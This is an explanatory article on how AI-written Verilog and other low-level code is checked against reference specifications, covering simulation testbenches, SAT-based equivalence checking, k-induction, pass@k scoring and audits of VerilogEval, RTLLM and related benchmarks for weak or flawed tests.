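# AI-generated hardware and low-level code checked against reference specifications

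## Reference specifications and how a design is checked against them

Large language models now write descriptions of digital circuits, floating-point routines and other low-level code. Such code often has an exact reference specification, which may be a trusted circuit, a program, a published standard or a set of logical formulas that defines what the code should compute. Engineers have long checked hand-made hardware against such references, and researchers now apply the same methods to model-written code. How strongly a passed check supports correctness depends on which inputs it covered and how much of the intended behaviour the reference specified.

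The methods developed because bugs in finished chips are expensive, and manufacturers cannot patch chips the way they can patch software. Liu, Lu and colleagues report in *LLM-Assisted Circuit Verification* that a single division bug in the Pentium processor cost Intel around $475 million. Checking also takes up much of a project's budget and time. Zheng, Imperial and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification*, cite estimates of 60 to 70% of the cost and schedule of chip development.

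### Circuits written as text

Designers describe most digital circuits at the register-transfer level, or RTL: as registers, which hold bits from one clock tick to the next, and the logic between them. They usually write in Verilog or its successor SystemVerilog. An adder for two 8-bit numbers takes a few lines:

```verilog
module adder8(input [7:0] a, b, output [7:0] y);
  assign y = a + b;
endmodule
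```

Here `[7:0]` means a bundle of eight wires. The `assign` line describes a permanent connection, not an instruction that runs once, so `y` changes whenever `a` or `b` does. The adder has no memory, and engineers call such a circuit combinational. A sequential circuit does have memory. The following fragment keeps a running total, which it updates at each rising edge of the clock and sets to zero on reset:

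```verilog
always @(posedge clk)
  if (rst) total <= 8'd0;
  else     total <= total + a;
```

Even a request as simple as "an 8-bit adder" leaves open what the circuit should output when the sum does not fit in eight bits. This design drops the carry, so adding 200 and 100 gives 44, but the person who asked may have wanted a ninth output bit.

### What serves as a reference

The most direct reference is another circuit, called the reference design or golden design. It specifies the output in every clock cycle, so a candidate that computes the right value one cycle late does not match it.

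A reference model is a program, often in C or C++, that computes what the hardware should output. Berkeley SoftFloat, for instance, implements floating-point arithmetic in software for five number formats. A C function has no clock, so anyone who checks RTL against one must also specify when the circuit's output is due.

The natural reference for a processor is the definition of its instruction set, which gives the effect of each instruction on registers and memory. RISC-V International's *Formal Specification of the RISC-V ISA* is a machine-readable definition of the format, encoding and meaning of instructions in the open RISC-V architecture. An instruction-set simulator is a program that executes instructions according to such a definition, and engineers can run it alongside the processor under test. The definition does not specify how many cycles an instruction takes or how the processor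 overlaps instructions.

The IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic defines number formats, rounding and the handling of exceptional cases such as division by zero. It is written in prose, so someone has to translate it into a program or formulas before a machine can check a design against it. The standard also leaves a few choices to the implementer.

A formal specification is a requirement written in a language with exact meaning, so a machine can check a proof that a program or circuit meets it. It need not describe how to compute the answer. For example, "The output list is in ascending order and has the same elements as the input list" specifies sorting without prescribing a method.

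### Simulation with a testbench

A testbench is a program that feeds chosen inputs to a simulated circuit and checks its outputs, often against those of a reference. Zheng and colleagues say simulation is still the dominant approach in industry, and VerilogEval, the best-known benchmark of model-written Verilog, also scores by simulation. A pass means the design's outputs matched the reference's for the inputs in the testbench.

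A small example gives an idea of what can slip through. Suppose a model produces an 8-bit adder with the following fault:

```verilog
assign y = (a == 8'd173 && b == 8'd94) ? 8'd0 : a + b;
```

The correct output for 173 and 94 is 11 (267 with the carry dropped), and this circuit outputs 0. On every other input it is right. There are 2^16 = 65,536 input pairs, so one random test finds the fault with probability 1/65,536, and 1,000 independent random tests find it with probability

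1 − (1 − 1/65,536)^1000 ≈ 0.015,

or about 1.5%. An even chance takes some 45,000 tests.

Few designers make this exact mistake, but real faults cluster in rare cases, such as a carry that crosses a boundary or a rounding condition that few operands trigger. A good testbench author targets those cases instead of drawing inputs at random. For an adder this small, one could also simulate all 65,536 input pairs, but this quickly becomes impractical as operands get wider. Two 16-bit operands give about 4.3 billion pairs, and two 32-bit operands give 1.8 × 10^19, which would take nearly 600 years to test at a billion tests a second.

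### Equivalence checking

Equivalence checking tries to prove automatically that two designs give the same outputs for every input, not just a sample, or to find an input on which they differ. It usually does this by joining the two designs into one circuit, called a miter. For the correct adder and the faulty one, this works as follows.

1. Connect the same 16 input wires to both adders.
2. Compare the outputs bit by bit with XOR gates. An XOR gate outputs 1 exactly when its two inputs differ.
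3. Combine the eight results with OR into a single wire, the trigger, which is 1 if at least one output bit differs.
4. Use a SAT solver to search for an input that makes the trigger 1.

YosysHQ's manual page *miter* describes a command that builds this joint circuit automatically in Yosys, an open-source toolkit for hardware design. Some checking flows reverse the signal so that it stays at 1 while the designs agree, but the logic of the check is the same.

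A SAT solver is a program that takes a formula over true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or establishes that none exist. To turn the miter into a formula, the tool gives every wire a variable and every gate a few clauses. An AND gate with inputs p and q and output r becomes

(¬p ∨ ¬q ∨ r) ∧ (p ∨ ¬r) ∧ (q ∨ ¬r),

which holds exactly when r equals p AND q. One last clause demands that the trigger be 1. The formula grows only in proportion to the number of gates.

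For the faulty adder, the solver returns a = 173, b = 94, a counterexample that an engineer can replay in a simulator to see the fault. Once someone repairs the line, the formula has no solution, which proves that the two adders agree on all 65,536 pairs. When a partial choice of values leads to a contradiction, the solver records a new clause that rules out every other assignment with the same conflict. This lets it discard many inputs at once instead of trying the pairs one at a time.

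The approach also works on designs too large to simulate exhaustively. An example in YosysHQ's *Symbolic model checking* compares a 32-bit adder, built from two 16-bit halves with a carry between them, with the plain expression `a + b`. The solver proves the two equal using a formula with 945 variables and 2,505 clauses. Other designs can be much harder to check. Seufert and Scholl (2026) note in *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* that combinational equivalence is coNP-complete, which means that every known method takes exponential time on the worst cases. Multipliers are a well-known source of hard cases.

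### Circuits with memory

A sequential circuit's output depends on its stored bits as well as its current inputs, so two circuits must be compared over sequences of inputs rather than at a single moment. In the sequential miter that Seufert and Scholl define, the two circuits receive the same inputs but keep their own registers and starting values. They are equivalent if the trigger stays at 0 for every possible input sequence.

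One way to look for a difference is to unroll the miter. The tool makes one copy of the logic for each clock cycle, connects the registers of each copy to the next, and runs the solver on the whole chain. This check is bounded, so 20 copies cover every input sequence of 20 cycles but miss a difference that first appears in cycle 21.

Tools cover all cycles by using k-induction, which *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver* (Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck, 2000) describes in detail. Let E(i) mean that the outputs agree in cycle i. The proof that E(i) holds for every cycle has two parts.

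- Base case: from the reset state, E(0), …, E(k−1) hold for every input sequence.
- Induction step: from any state at all, if E(0), …, E(k−1) hold, then E(k) holds.

If the solver proves both, the outputs agree in every cycle, even though the solver has checked only chains of k + 1 cycles.

The difficulty is that "any state at all" includes states the circuits never enter in practice. In an example from Seufert and Scholl, one circuit computes the AND of three inputs and delays the result by two cycles, while the other stores the inputs first and combines them on the way to the output. If both circuits start from all zeros, their outputs always agree. But the induction step fails for k = 1, because the solver can pick a starting state, unreachable from reset, in which the outputs match but the registers behind them do not. The mismatch then reaches the output a cycle later. For k = 2 the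 step succeeds, because two cycles are enough for the shared inputs to refill every register.

A larger k does not always help, because unreachable states can form a loop in which the outputs agree for any number of steps before they differ. Sheeran and colleagues fix this by requiring all states along the chain to be distinct. The method then always reaches an answer in principle, but the number of extra constraints grows with the square of the chain's length.

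A failed induction step therefore reveals little about the design. YosysHQ's *Unexpected behaviour FAQs* explains that a base-case failure is a real fault that starts from reset, whereas an induction failure only means that the tool could not complete a proof. The tool can thus prove equivalence, produce a counterexample, or stop without an answer because the induction fails or time runs out. The hardware-design site ZipCPU (2018) gives an exercise in which a design passes the bounded check but fails the induction, so the tool reports UNKNOWN. Benchmark designers have to decide how to score these inconclusive checks, since counting them as failures may reject correct designs and counting them as passes may accept wrong ones.

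Inconclusive results are common enough to shape how the tools work. Sequential equivalence is PSPACE-complete, which most theorists believe makes it harder than any problem in coNP, and k-induction on the whole problem never succeeded in Seufert and Scholl's experiments. Equivalence checkers usually work piece by piece instead. They use simulation to find pairs of internal signals that seem always to agree, prove a pair by induction, and merge the two signals before moving on. They can also cut the designs into matching parts. In an example from YosysHQ's *Getting Started*, a small processor has a deliberate bug in its shifter, and the tool fails to prove one of 44 partitions, which shows the engineer where to look.

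"Proved" can also mean less than full equivalence. *NotSoTiny* (Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis et al., 2025), a benchmark of model-written Verilog, uses the Yosys command `equiv_induct` with a depth of 30. The paper describes a base case from reset and cautions that the check may miss bugs that need more than 30 cycles to appear. YosysHQ's manual page, *Equivalence checking*, describes the command differently, as proving that two circuits will not diverge after they have produced equal outputs for at least N cycles. YosysHQ calls this a "weak definition of 'equivalence'" and relies on simulation for confidence that the circuits agree just after reset. By this account, the check can miss differences at the beginning of the run, not at the end. For example, a circuit that outputs a stray 1 in its first cycle and 0 ever after would count as equivalent to one that always outputs 0.

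### Model checking and deductive proof

Often the specification is a property that the circuit should have, rather than a second design. For example, two devices should never drive the same wire at once. Model checking automatically searches a design's reachable states for a violation of such a property. Sequential equivalence checking is in effect a special case, in which the design is the miter and the property is that the trigger stays at 0.

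An example in YosysHQ's documentation shows how a solver's search can catch a fault that a testbench might miss. A circuit sends data over a common on-chip protocol in which the receiver signals when it is ready. One condition in the sender is wrongly inverted, but the fault stays hidden as long as the receiver is always ready, as it might be in a simple testbench. When the solver can set the ready signal freely over 50 time steps, it finds a sequence that makes the sender output the wrong data. After the condition is corrected, the solver finds no such sequence, though this result covers only those 50 steps and the ten data values that the property lists.

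Deductive proof works on the text of a program and a formal specification, which states what the program may assume about its input and what must be true of its output (the postcondition). The author usually adds invariants, facts that hold on every pass through a loop. A verifier such as Dafny, Verus or Lean accepts the program only if the resulting logical obligations have proofs. In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver finds most of these proofs, while Lean checks proofs that a person or a model has written, often with the help of automation. Because the argument follows the structure of the program, it can cover lists of any length and loops with any number of passes, without a bound like the 50 steps above.

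All of this depends on the postcondition. For example, a function that should return the largest element of a non-empty list of integers might have the postcondition "the result is at least as large as every element". A program that returns the sum of the elements' absolute values meets this postcondition, and the verifier will accept a correct proof that it does. The specification is weak, meaning that some wrong outputs also satisfy it. Adding "and the result is an element of the list" leaves exactly one permissible output.

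### Scoring repeated attempts

A language model can give a different answer each time it receives the same task, so studies usually draw several and report pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k generated answers passes the check. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the estimator now in general use. For each problem one generates n answers, with n at least k, counts the c that pass, and computes

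pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k answers that contain no passing one. The benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

If 5 of 20 generated answers pass (n = 20, c = 5), pass@1 is 1 − 15/20, or 25%. For k = 5, 3,003 of the 15,504 possible selections contain only failures, so pass@5 is about 81%. Chen and colleagues warn against the shortcut 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, which is biased and would give 76% here. Generating only k answers and checking whether any passes gives an unbiased but noisy estimate, so they generated 200 per problem to reduce the noise.

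The same model on the same problem scores 25% or 81% depending on k, so a score means little without its k. As Chen and colleagues point out, pass@k amounts to letting an oracle that knows the tests pick the best of k answers. A hardware team with a reference design and an equivalence checker has such an oracle, which a programmer without tests lacks. The higher figures are therefore more relevant in this field than in much of software. However, c counts every answer that passed whatever check was used, so the faulty adder raises the score if the testbench misses its fault.

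### What every check takes on trust

The reference itself can be wrong. In *Berkeley SoftFloat*, Hauser reports that releases 3 through 3c of the library had bugs in their square-root functions, which he believes he fixed in release 3d. If circuits had been compared with the earlier functions on every input, a correct circuit would have failed and one with the same bugs would have passed.

The checking tool can also be wrong. Since 2024 the Hardware Model Checking Competition has required every entrant to back its answers with certificates that a separate program can check, as Froleyks, Yu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition*. If the property fails, the certificate is a sequence of inputs to replay. If it holds, the certificate is a second circuit that encodes an inductive argument, which the separate program confirms with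 five SAT queries and one simpler test. For the winning tool, checking the certificates of all 248 problems it solved added 34% to the running time. Users then have to trust the certificate checker and its SAT solver, but not the far more complicated model checker. Seufert and Scholl know of no dedicated equivalence checker besides their own that produces certificates.

The check also depends on a statement that links the two artefacts, which is easy to overlook because it is often only a few lines of a script. It determines which inputs and outputs correspond, what state each design starts in, which inputs are legal, and what counts as agreement. If an engineer adds the assumption that `a` is always below 128, the solver now reports the faulty adder as equivalent to the correct one. The report is true under that assumption, since the search no longer includes the pair (173, 94).

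Undefined values also loosen the link between the reference and the candidate. A Verilog design may output x, meaning that the designer does not care about the bit or that a register has no known starting value. According to YosysHQ's *Equivalence and X-Propagation*, the company's EQY checker lets an x from the reference match any value from the candidate. The reference must therefore allow everything the candidate does, but it may also allow much that the candidate never does. This is sensible because designers use x to leave room for a smaller or faster circuit. However, a reference that outputs only x would accept any candidate with the same inputs and outputs.

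## Benchmarks scored by simulation: VerilogEval, its successors and audits of their tests

Most published figures on how well language models write Verilog come from simulating the generated code with a testbench. Since VerilogEval appeared in 2023, leading systems have gone from solving fewer than half of its problems to solving nearly all of them. Researchers have responded with harder benchmarks and, in 2026, with audits of the tests, which found testbenches that pass wrong designs and tasks that fail correct ones.

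### VerilogEval

*VerilogEval* (Liu, Pinckney and colleagues, 2023) collects 156 problems from HDLBits, a website of exercises for Verilog learners. The problems range from simple combinational circuits to finite state machines, which move between a fixed set of states according to their inputs. Each solution is a single module with no sub-modules.

HDLBits often specifies an exercise with a schematic, state diagram or waveform, which a text-only model cannot read, so the team prepared two sets of text descriptions. They converted all 156 problems by hand for VerilogEval-Human, writing state diagrams as lists of transitions and waveforms as tables of signal values. They also tried to specify details that an exercise may leave open, such as whether a reset takes effect immediately or only at a clock edge.

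VerilogEval created its Machine set by having GPT-3.5 describe each reference solution in words, keeping a description only if a model could produce a passing design from it. The first round, with 100 attempts per problem, yielded 108 usable descriptions, and further sampling raised the total to 143. The Machine set is easier than the Human set because it leaves out problems that no attempt solved, and because many of its descriptions follow the reference code line by line. GPT-4's pass@1 was 60.0% on the Machine set and 43.5% on the Human set. Later studies have mostly used the Human set.

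The problem `vectorr` shows how the scoring works. The model receives one sentence, which tells it to reverse the order of the bits in an 8-bit input, and the header of the module:

```verilog
module top_module(
  input  [7:0] in,
  output [7:0] out
);
```

The model has to supply the rest. The reference solution does it in one statement:

```verilog
assign {out[0],out[1],out[2],out[3],
        out[4],out[5],out[6],out[7]} = in;
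```

A candidate may use a loop or eight separate assignments instead, since only the outputs count. Icarus Verilog, an open-source simulator, runs the candidate and the reference on the same inputs. The testbench compares their outputs at clock edges if the circuit is sequential, and whenever an input changes if it is combinational. Some inputs are hand-picked patterns. The rest are random and run from a few hundred clock cycles for simple problems to several thousand for complex ones.

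Random tests catch candidates that are wrong on most inputs. A candidate that forgets to reverse the bits agrees with the reference only on the 16 palindromes among the 256 possible inputs, so ten random tests would miss it about once in 10^12 trials. But a candidate that is wrong on only one of the 256 inputs would pass 300 random tests about 31% of the time.

### Scores from 2023 to 2026

*Revisiting VerilogEval* (Pinckney, Batten and colleagues, 2024) introduced a second version of the benchmark, with revised descriptions or testbenches for 14 problems. It kept the original format, in which the model completes a module from its header, and added a chat-style format called specification-to-RTL, in which the model writes a whole module from a description. In the new format, GPT-4o passed 63% and the open model Llama 3.1 405B passed 58%. The wording of the prompt had a large effect for some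 models. GPT-4's score shifted by about two points with even small changes in line breaks and punctuation.

Two figures from 2026 seem to conflict. *ChipBench* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading systems already exceed 95% on VerilogEval and similar benchmarks. In an NVIDIA error analysis, *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the best of 17 models scores 90.8%.

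The two papers measured different things. The NVIDIA team used the first version of the Human set and drew ten separate answers per problem. Each model answered in a single turn, without a compiler or simulator, and 90.8% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers passed. Yu and colleagues name MAGE as the system that exceeds 95%. In MAGE, several language-model agents sample designs, debug them and choose among them, so it can find and repair an error that would have counted as a failure in the NVIDIA study.

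The same model can score more than ten points higher inside an agent framework than when it writes the code directly. Kong, Abdelwahab and colleagues (2026), in *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the second version of VerilogEval. Its pass rate was 85.3% when it wrote the code directly and 98.1% inside their agent framework, VeriRefine. The framework first has the model state what kind of logic drives each signal and under which conditions the signal changes. It then checks that account against the specification, generates the Verilog and simulates it with a testbench also generated from the specification. After a failure, it determines whether the model misread the specification or made a coding error, and repeats the corresponding step.

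*EvolVE* (Hsin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reached the same 98.1% with DeepSeek-R1 and a tree search over up to 300 candidates, which stops when a candidate passes every test. The first candidate solved 84.6% of the problems, and 300 independent answers from the same model solved 95.5%. Repeated attempts therefore added about 11 points, and the tree search added another 2.6.

| VerilogEval version | System | Conditions | Solved |
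|---|---|---|---|
| Human, v1 | GPT-4 (2023) | one answer | 43.5% |
| v2, specification-to-RTL | GPT-4o (2024) | one answer | 63% |
| Human, v1 | Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | one answer, no tools | 90.8% |
| Human, v2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | direct generation | 85.3% |
| Human, v2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with VeriRefine (2026) | checks, simulation and repair | 98.1% |
| v2, specification-to-RTL | DeepSeek-R1 with EvolVE (2026) | search over up to 300 candidates | 98.1% |

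Liu, Yang and colleagues also sorted the failures by stage. They found that 2.4% of the answers from Claude Opus 4.6 did not parse and 0.3% broke other rules of the language. Another 2.2% failed in simulation on problems that the model solved at least once in ten attempts, and 4.2% failed in simulation on problems that it never solved. They call this last group unsolvable and attribute it to missing knowledge, though they concede that the model might solve some of these problems with more attempts.

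Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on Verilog cut the share of answers that failed before simulation from 35.7% to 3.0% and raised the pass rate from 49.0% to 75.0%. The share that failed in simulation also rose, from 15.3% to 22.0%. More of the wrong answers now compiled, and only the testbench could catch those.

### Harder benchmarks

VerilogEval's reference solutions average about 16 lines. RTLLM, another early benchmark, has somewhat larger circuits. It began with 30 arithmetic and logic designs, and its second version has 50, each with a description, a testbench and a human-written reference. As Bhadra (2026) explains in *GateTruth*, the testbenches check the outputs and print a fixed message if every check passes. Kong and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 64% of RTLLM v2.0 directly and 94% with VeriRefine.

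One RTLLM design, `pulse_detect`, shows how exact the timing has to be. The circuit must output a 1 in the last cycle of every pulse that goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, so the input 01010 should produce 00101. Both models that Kong and colleagues tried without the framework wrote circuits that detected the pulse but signalled it too late. One circuit stored the output in a register, which delays it by a cycle, and the other tied the output to the state that the circuit enters after the pulse has ended. Both failed the testbench, though a person reading the code might well accept either.

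In 2025, NVIDIA researchers released Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems (CVDP), which covers verification tasks as well as design. In *RTL-BenchMT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran models on two of CVDP's task groups. Claude 3.7 passed 21.3% of the 94 tasks in one group and 39.0% of the 77 in the other, while GPT-4o passed 19.1% and 35.1%. By comparison, Claude 3.7 passed 76.3% of the second version of VerilogEval.

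ChipBench has 44 modules for Verilog generation, 89 debugging tasks and a set of tasks in which the model writes a reference model. The 44 modules come from open-source processors and online judging platforms. They average 62 lines and 439 logic cells, compared with an average of 31 cells in the second version of VerilogEval. Six use sub-modules, and the prompt includes the sub-modules' code. Each test combines hand-designed corner cases with more than 1,000 random stimuli. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash both scored 30.74% (pass@1), and MAGE scored 37.41%.

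These percentages are coarse, so small gaps between models mean little, although the large drop from VerilogEval is beyond doubt. Yu and colleagues average the pass rates of three categories with equal weight, even though the categories have 29, nine and six modules. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 36.67%, 22.22% and 33.33% in them, respectively. Weighting by the number of modules would give it about 33%, and one more solved module in the smallest category would raise its published average by 5.6 points.

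A thousand random stimuli may also be too few for circuits of this size, since they would usually miss even the fault in the previous section's 8-bit adder. The corner cases help only if their author anticipated the fault.

The reference-model tasks reverse the usual roles by using a trusted Verilog design to check a program the model wrote. The test harness converts the Verilog to C++ and compares it with the program on random inputs. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 13.33% when writing the program in Python, passing 40% of the self-contained modules and none in the other two categories. Verification teams write such programs to check circuits, so a team that let a model produce both the circuit and its reference model would need an independent way to check the reference model.

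The harness holds the reset signal on for the first 20 cycles and ignores the outputs during that time, because a Python program has no equivalent of Verilog's unknown value x. This avoids failing correct programs over their start-up values. The harness then leaves reset off for the rest of the run, so a program that mishandles a reset in the middle of operation will pass.

### Measuring testbenches with planted faults

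All of these scores are reliable only if the testbenches catch wrong designs. Mutation testing, which software engineers have long used, checks this by planting faults in copies of the reference. Each altered copy is called a mutant. The testbench kills a mutant by reporting a failure, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

The running total from the previous section can serve as an example:

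```verilog
always @(posedge clk)
  if (rst) total <= 8'd0;
  else     total <= total + a;
```

One mutant replaces `rst` with `!rst`, another changes `+` to `-`, and a third replaces the last assignment with `total <= total`, so the register never changes after reset. A testbench that always sets `a` to zero would pass the second and third mutants, because adding zero, subtracting zero and doing nothing all give the same total.

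Bhadra, an independent researcher, applied the method to RTLLM v2.0 in August 2026. The audit treats each design as follows.

1. It runs the unmodified reference on RTLLM's own testbench and excludes the design if this fails.
2. It creates a mutant at every place in the code where one of a fixed set of changes applies. The changes include inverting an output, flipping the polarity of a reset and moving the boundary of a comparison.
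3. It simulates each mutant with the testbench and records whether the success message appears.
4. It divides the number of killed mutants by the total. If a simulation runs out of time, the audit retries it once with a longer limit, and a mutant that times out again counts against the testbench.

Of the 50 designs, 46 passed the first step. Their testbenches had a median mutation score of 74.0%, and 33 of them (72%) fell below Bhadra's minimum of 95%. The other 13 killed every mutant. Across all 46 designs, the testbenches killed 440 of 775 mutants, 320 survived, and 15 simulations timed out. Scores were lowest for the designs with the most mutants, which tend to be the larger ones. The median score for the top third by number of mutants was 61.4%.

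Three testbenches detected none of their mutants. The `adder_8bit` testbench passed the design's only mutant, which inverts the sum. The `square_wave` testbench passed six mutants, some of which invert the output. All ten `edge_detect` mutants make a register keep its old value, so that result shows only that the testbench misses this type of fault.

#### Mutants that no test can kill

Some mutants behave exactly like the original. Consider a circuit that outputs the larger of two numbers:

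```verilog
assign m = (a > b) ? a : b;
```

If a mutant changes `>` to `>=`, it differs from the original only in which input it selects when `a` equals `b`, and the output is the same either way. No testbench can kill such an equivalent mutant, so it lowers the mutation score of even a perfect testbench.

Bhadra did not remove equivalent mutants from the RTLLM counts. A design with fewer than 20 mutants falls below the 95% threshold if one survives, and the median RTLLM design had 10.5. Some of the 33 testbenches may therefore have missed no real faults. An equivalence checker could identify many of the equivalent mutants by comparing each survivor with the reference, but the audit did not use one. Equivalent mutants cannot account for every survivor, however, because inverting an output that matters always changes what the circuit does.

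The median score also depends on the mix of mutants the generator makes. Mutants in which a register keeps its old value make up 47% of the total. Testbenches missed 80% of the mutants that invert a bitwise operation but only 12% of those classed as inverted registered outputs. A surviving mutant shows that a wrong design could pass, but not that any model has written one like it, so the audit does not measure by how many points RTLLM scores are too high.

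#### The auditor's own tests

GateTruth also includes a benchmark of 60 generation tasks, whose testbenches Bhadra held to the same 95% minimum. An early version of the paper wrongly reported that all 60 met it.

The generator had skipped 72 mutants that the author had judged equivalent by reasoning about the code. When Bhadra ran them, the testbenches killed 36, so at least half of these judgments were wrong. This reduced the number of passing testbenches to 49. The program had also counted mutants as killed if they failed to compile or if a separate formal check caught them, though neither result shows whether the simulation tests work. Correcting this left 46 of 60 testbenches passing. An outside reviewer found one more bug. If the set of hidden tests was missing, every mutant failed for lack of tests, and the program counted each failure as a kill, which produced a perfect score.

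The comparison with RTLLM is also uneven, because GateTruth's tests were written with the mutation score in mind and RTLLM's were not. Bhadra wrote ten of GateTruth's testbenches before measuring them, and their median score was 77.5%, close to RTLLM's 74.0%. Bhadra then revised the ten specifically to reach 95%, though seven still fall short.

AI coding assistants drafted most of GateTruth's tasks, references and tests, and Bhadra, its only maintainer, reviewed and approved them alone. Repeated runs on a sample of the RTLLM designs gave identical results, which shows that the program is consistent but not that its counting rules are right. The records for each RTLLM design are public, so others can check the individual mutants. The most striking results, such as the inverted adder, do not depend on the threshold or on Bhadra's judgment about equivalence.

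The audit does not cover VerilogEval. Hsin and colleagues describe its inputs as sparse but do not give it a mutation score. Running an equivalence checker on the models' actual outputs is a more direct way to find wrong designs among those that passed.

Outsiders cannot audit CVDP's tests this way, because mutation testing needs a correct design to alter and NVIDIA withholds its reference solutions to keep them out of training data. Bhadra found no usable reference in the 302 public tasks examined. The policy guards against scores inflated by training on the solutions, but it also prevents outsiders from measuring how much weak tests inflate scores.

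Models may have memorized the public benchmarks. To test for this, Wang and colleagues rewrote task descriptions in four other styles without changing their meaning. The score of CodeV, a model fine-tuned for Verilog, fell by 9.6%, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek lost a little. Llama improved by as much as 6.1%, so part of any such change reflects how a model responds to different wording. CodeV's drop was still the largest and is consistent with the model having learned the benchmark's phrasing.

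### Tasks that fail correct designs

Weak testbenches inflate models' scores, while unclear or contradictory tasks lower them. Wang and colleagues searched for such tasks by collecting the problems that several models all failed. An AI agent then compared the failed code with the description and the reference. If the code did what the description said, the agent looked for a mismatch between the description and the test. Engineers checked every flaw it reported.

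| Benchmark | Tasks that every model failed | Of these, confirmed as flawed | Flawed share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval-Machine v1 | 13 of 143 | 11 | 7.7% |
| VerilogEval-Human v1 | 21 of 156 | 14 | 9.0% |
| VerilogEval-Human v2 | 18 of 156 | 8 | 5.1% |
| RTLLM v1.1 | 8 of 50 | 5 | 10.0% |
| CVDP, group cid002 | 11 of 94 | 4 | 4.3% |
| CVDP, group cid003 | 28 of 77 | 5 | 6.5% |

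In one VerilogEval problem, the description numbers four input bits from 1 to 4, while the reference numbers them from 0 to 3. Other tasks do not specify whether a reset depends on the clock, so the model has to guess. A CVDP task contains sample code with a syntax error that models tend to copy.

This search can only find flaws that lower models' scores. A task whose test accepts wrong designs gets plenty of passes, so it never reaches the agent. The counts in the table and GateTruth's mutation scores therefore measure separate problems.

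The 14 flawed tasks make up 9.0% of the first version of VerilogEval-Human, but repairing them changed the scores by less than that. GPT-4o rose from 67.3% to 71.1%, and Claude 3.7 fell from 80.1% to 79.8%. Claude 3.7 must therefore still have failed most of the repaired tasks, or offset its gains on them with losses on other tasks.

#### Registers with no starting value

The NVIDIA study offers another view of these flaws. All 17 models together solved 150 of the 156 problems, and nobody solved the remaining six. Liu, Yang and colleagues put this down to complex reasoning over time or unusual specifications. But one of the six, `dff8`, merely calls for eight flip-flops, which are one-bit registers, that copy their inputs at each rising clock edge. The body of a correct answer fits on one line:

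```verilog
always @(posedge clk) q <= d;
```

The likely cause is the value of `q` before the first clock edge. A register without a reset starts a simulation as x. If the reference has an extra line that initializes its register to 0, the testbench compares 0 with x and may record a mismatch. Wang and colleagues found that some VerilogEval tests require registers to start at a fixed value that the description doesn't mention.

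In another of the six, `m2014_q4d`, a flip-flop stores the XOR of an input and its own previous output, again without a reset. The XOR of x with anything is x, so a design that starts at x in simulation stays at x for the whole run. A real flip-flop would settle at either 0 or 1 at power-on, but its value would be unpredictable.

This explanation is an inference. It fits `dff8`, `m2014_q4d` and a third problem, `mt2015_muxdff`, which also stores a value without a reset. It fits `ece241_2014_q4` less well, because that problem's description states that the flip-flops start at zero.

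The results by type of circuit also suggest that the tasks are partly at fault. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 95.6% on finite state machines but only 71.7% on the category that contains basic flip-flops. That category has 23 problems, including four of the six unsolved ones. The other two are among the ten problems on multiplexers (circuits that select one of several inputs). GPT-5.3 Codex scored exactly 80.0% on those ten, so all its answers to the other eight passed. Leaving out all six unsolved problems would raise Claude Opus 4.6's overall score from 90.8% to about 94.4%. At least part of what the paper describes as a limit on the models' knowledge may therefore be a limit of the benchmark.

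#### References that need repair

Hsin and colleagues worked with experienced chip designers to correct the second version of VerilogEval, and called the result Mod-VerilogEval v2. They removed the lines that give registers a starting value only in simulation, and added an explicit reset input to problems that needed one. They also fixed a selector whose logic contradicted its description, specified a shift register's direction, which the description had omitted, and corrected mismatched port names. Pinckney and colleagues had already made 14 other repairs.

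In at least four problems, the reference produced undefined (x) or disconnected outputs, which synthesis tools cannot turn into a circuit. Such a reference can make the score too high or too low. If the testbench accepts any value where the reference outputs x, wrong outputs pass at that point. If it requires an exact match, a candidate that outputs a definite 0 or 1 fails.

Bhadra found that RTLLM too has a broken reference, the one for the divider `radix2_div`, which fails its own testbench. For 123 divided by 123, the testbench contains the correct result, 0001 in hexadecimal, but the reference returns 6400. A correct divider may still pass because RTLLM's tests contain their own expected values. In a benchmark that takes its expected values from the reference, as VerilogEval does, the same error would cause every correct design to fail.

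#### Settings outside the circuit

A model can also lose points for reasons unrelated to the quality of the hardware it designs. In Bhadra's first run on the GateTruth tasks, each model could write at most 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text). Models that reason at length before answering sometimes reached the limit before they got to the code, and GPT-5 returned no usable design for 22 of the 60 tasks. When the limit was 16,384 tokens, GPT-5's passes rose from 28 to 43 and it moved from fifth place to first, while Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at 42. The method for extracting code from the answers also changed between the runs, but Bhadra argues that this could not have affected the scores.

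A similar problem may explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 1.11% on ChipBench, below both GPT-3.5 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also among the models that ran into GateTruth's lower limit. Yu and colleagues do not trace the cause of the ChipBench score, which is hard to believe as a measure of design ability.

GateTruth also rejects designs before simulation if a code checker issues certain warnings, mostly about signals of different widths. In the second run, 99 of the 185 failures came from designs for which the checker issued only warnings and no errors. Bhadra defends the rule because many companies forbid such code. But nobody has simulated these designs, and some may compute the right outputs.

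#### What a nearly perfect score requires

Hsin and colleagues report a score of 98.1% on the unrepaired second version of VerilogEval, which means that their search solved 153 of 156 problems. Wang and colleagues count eight flawed tasks in the Human set of that version. If their count applies to the tasks used in the search, at least five of the solved problems had descriptions that did not match or fully state what the test required.

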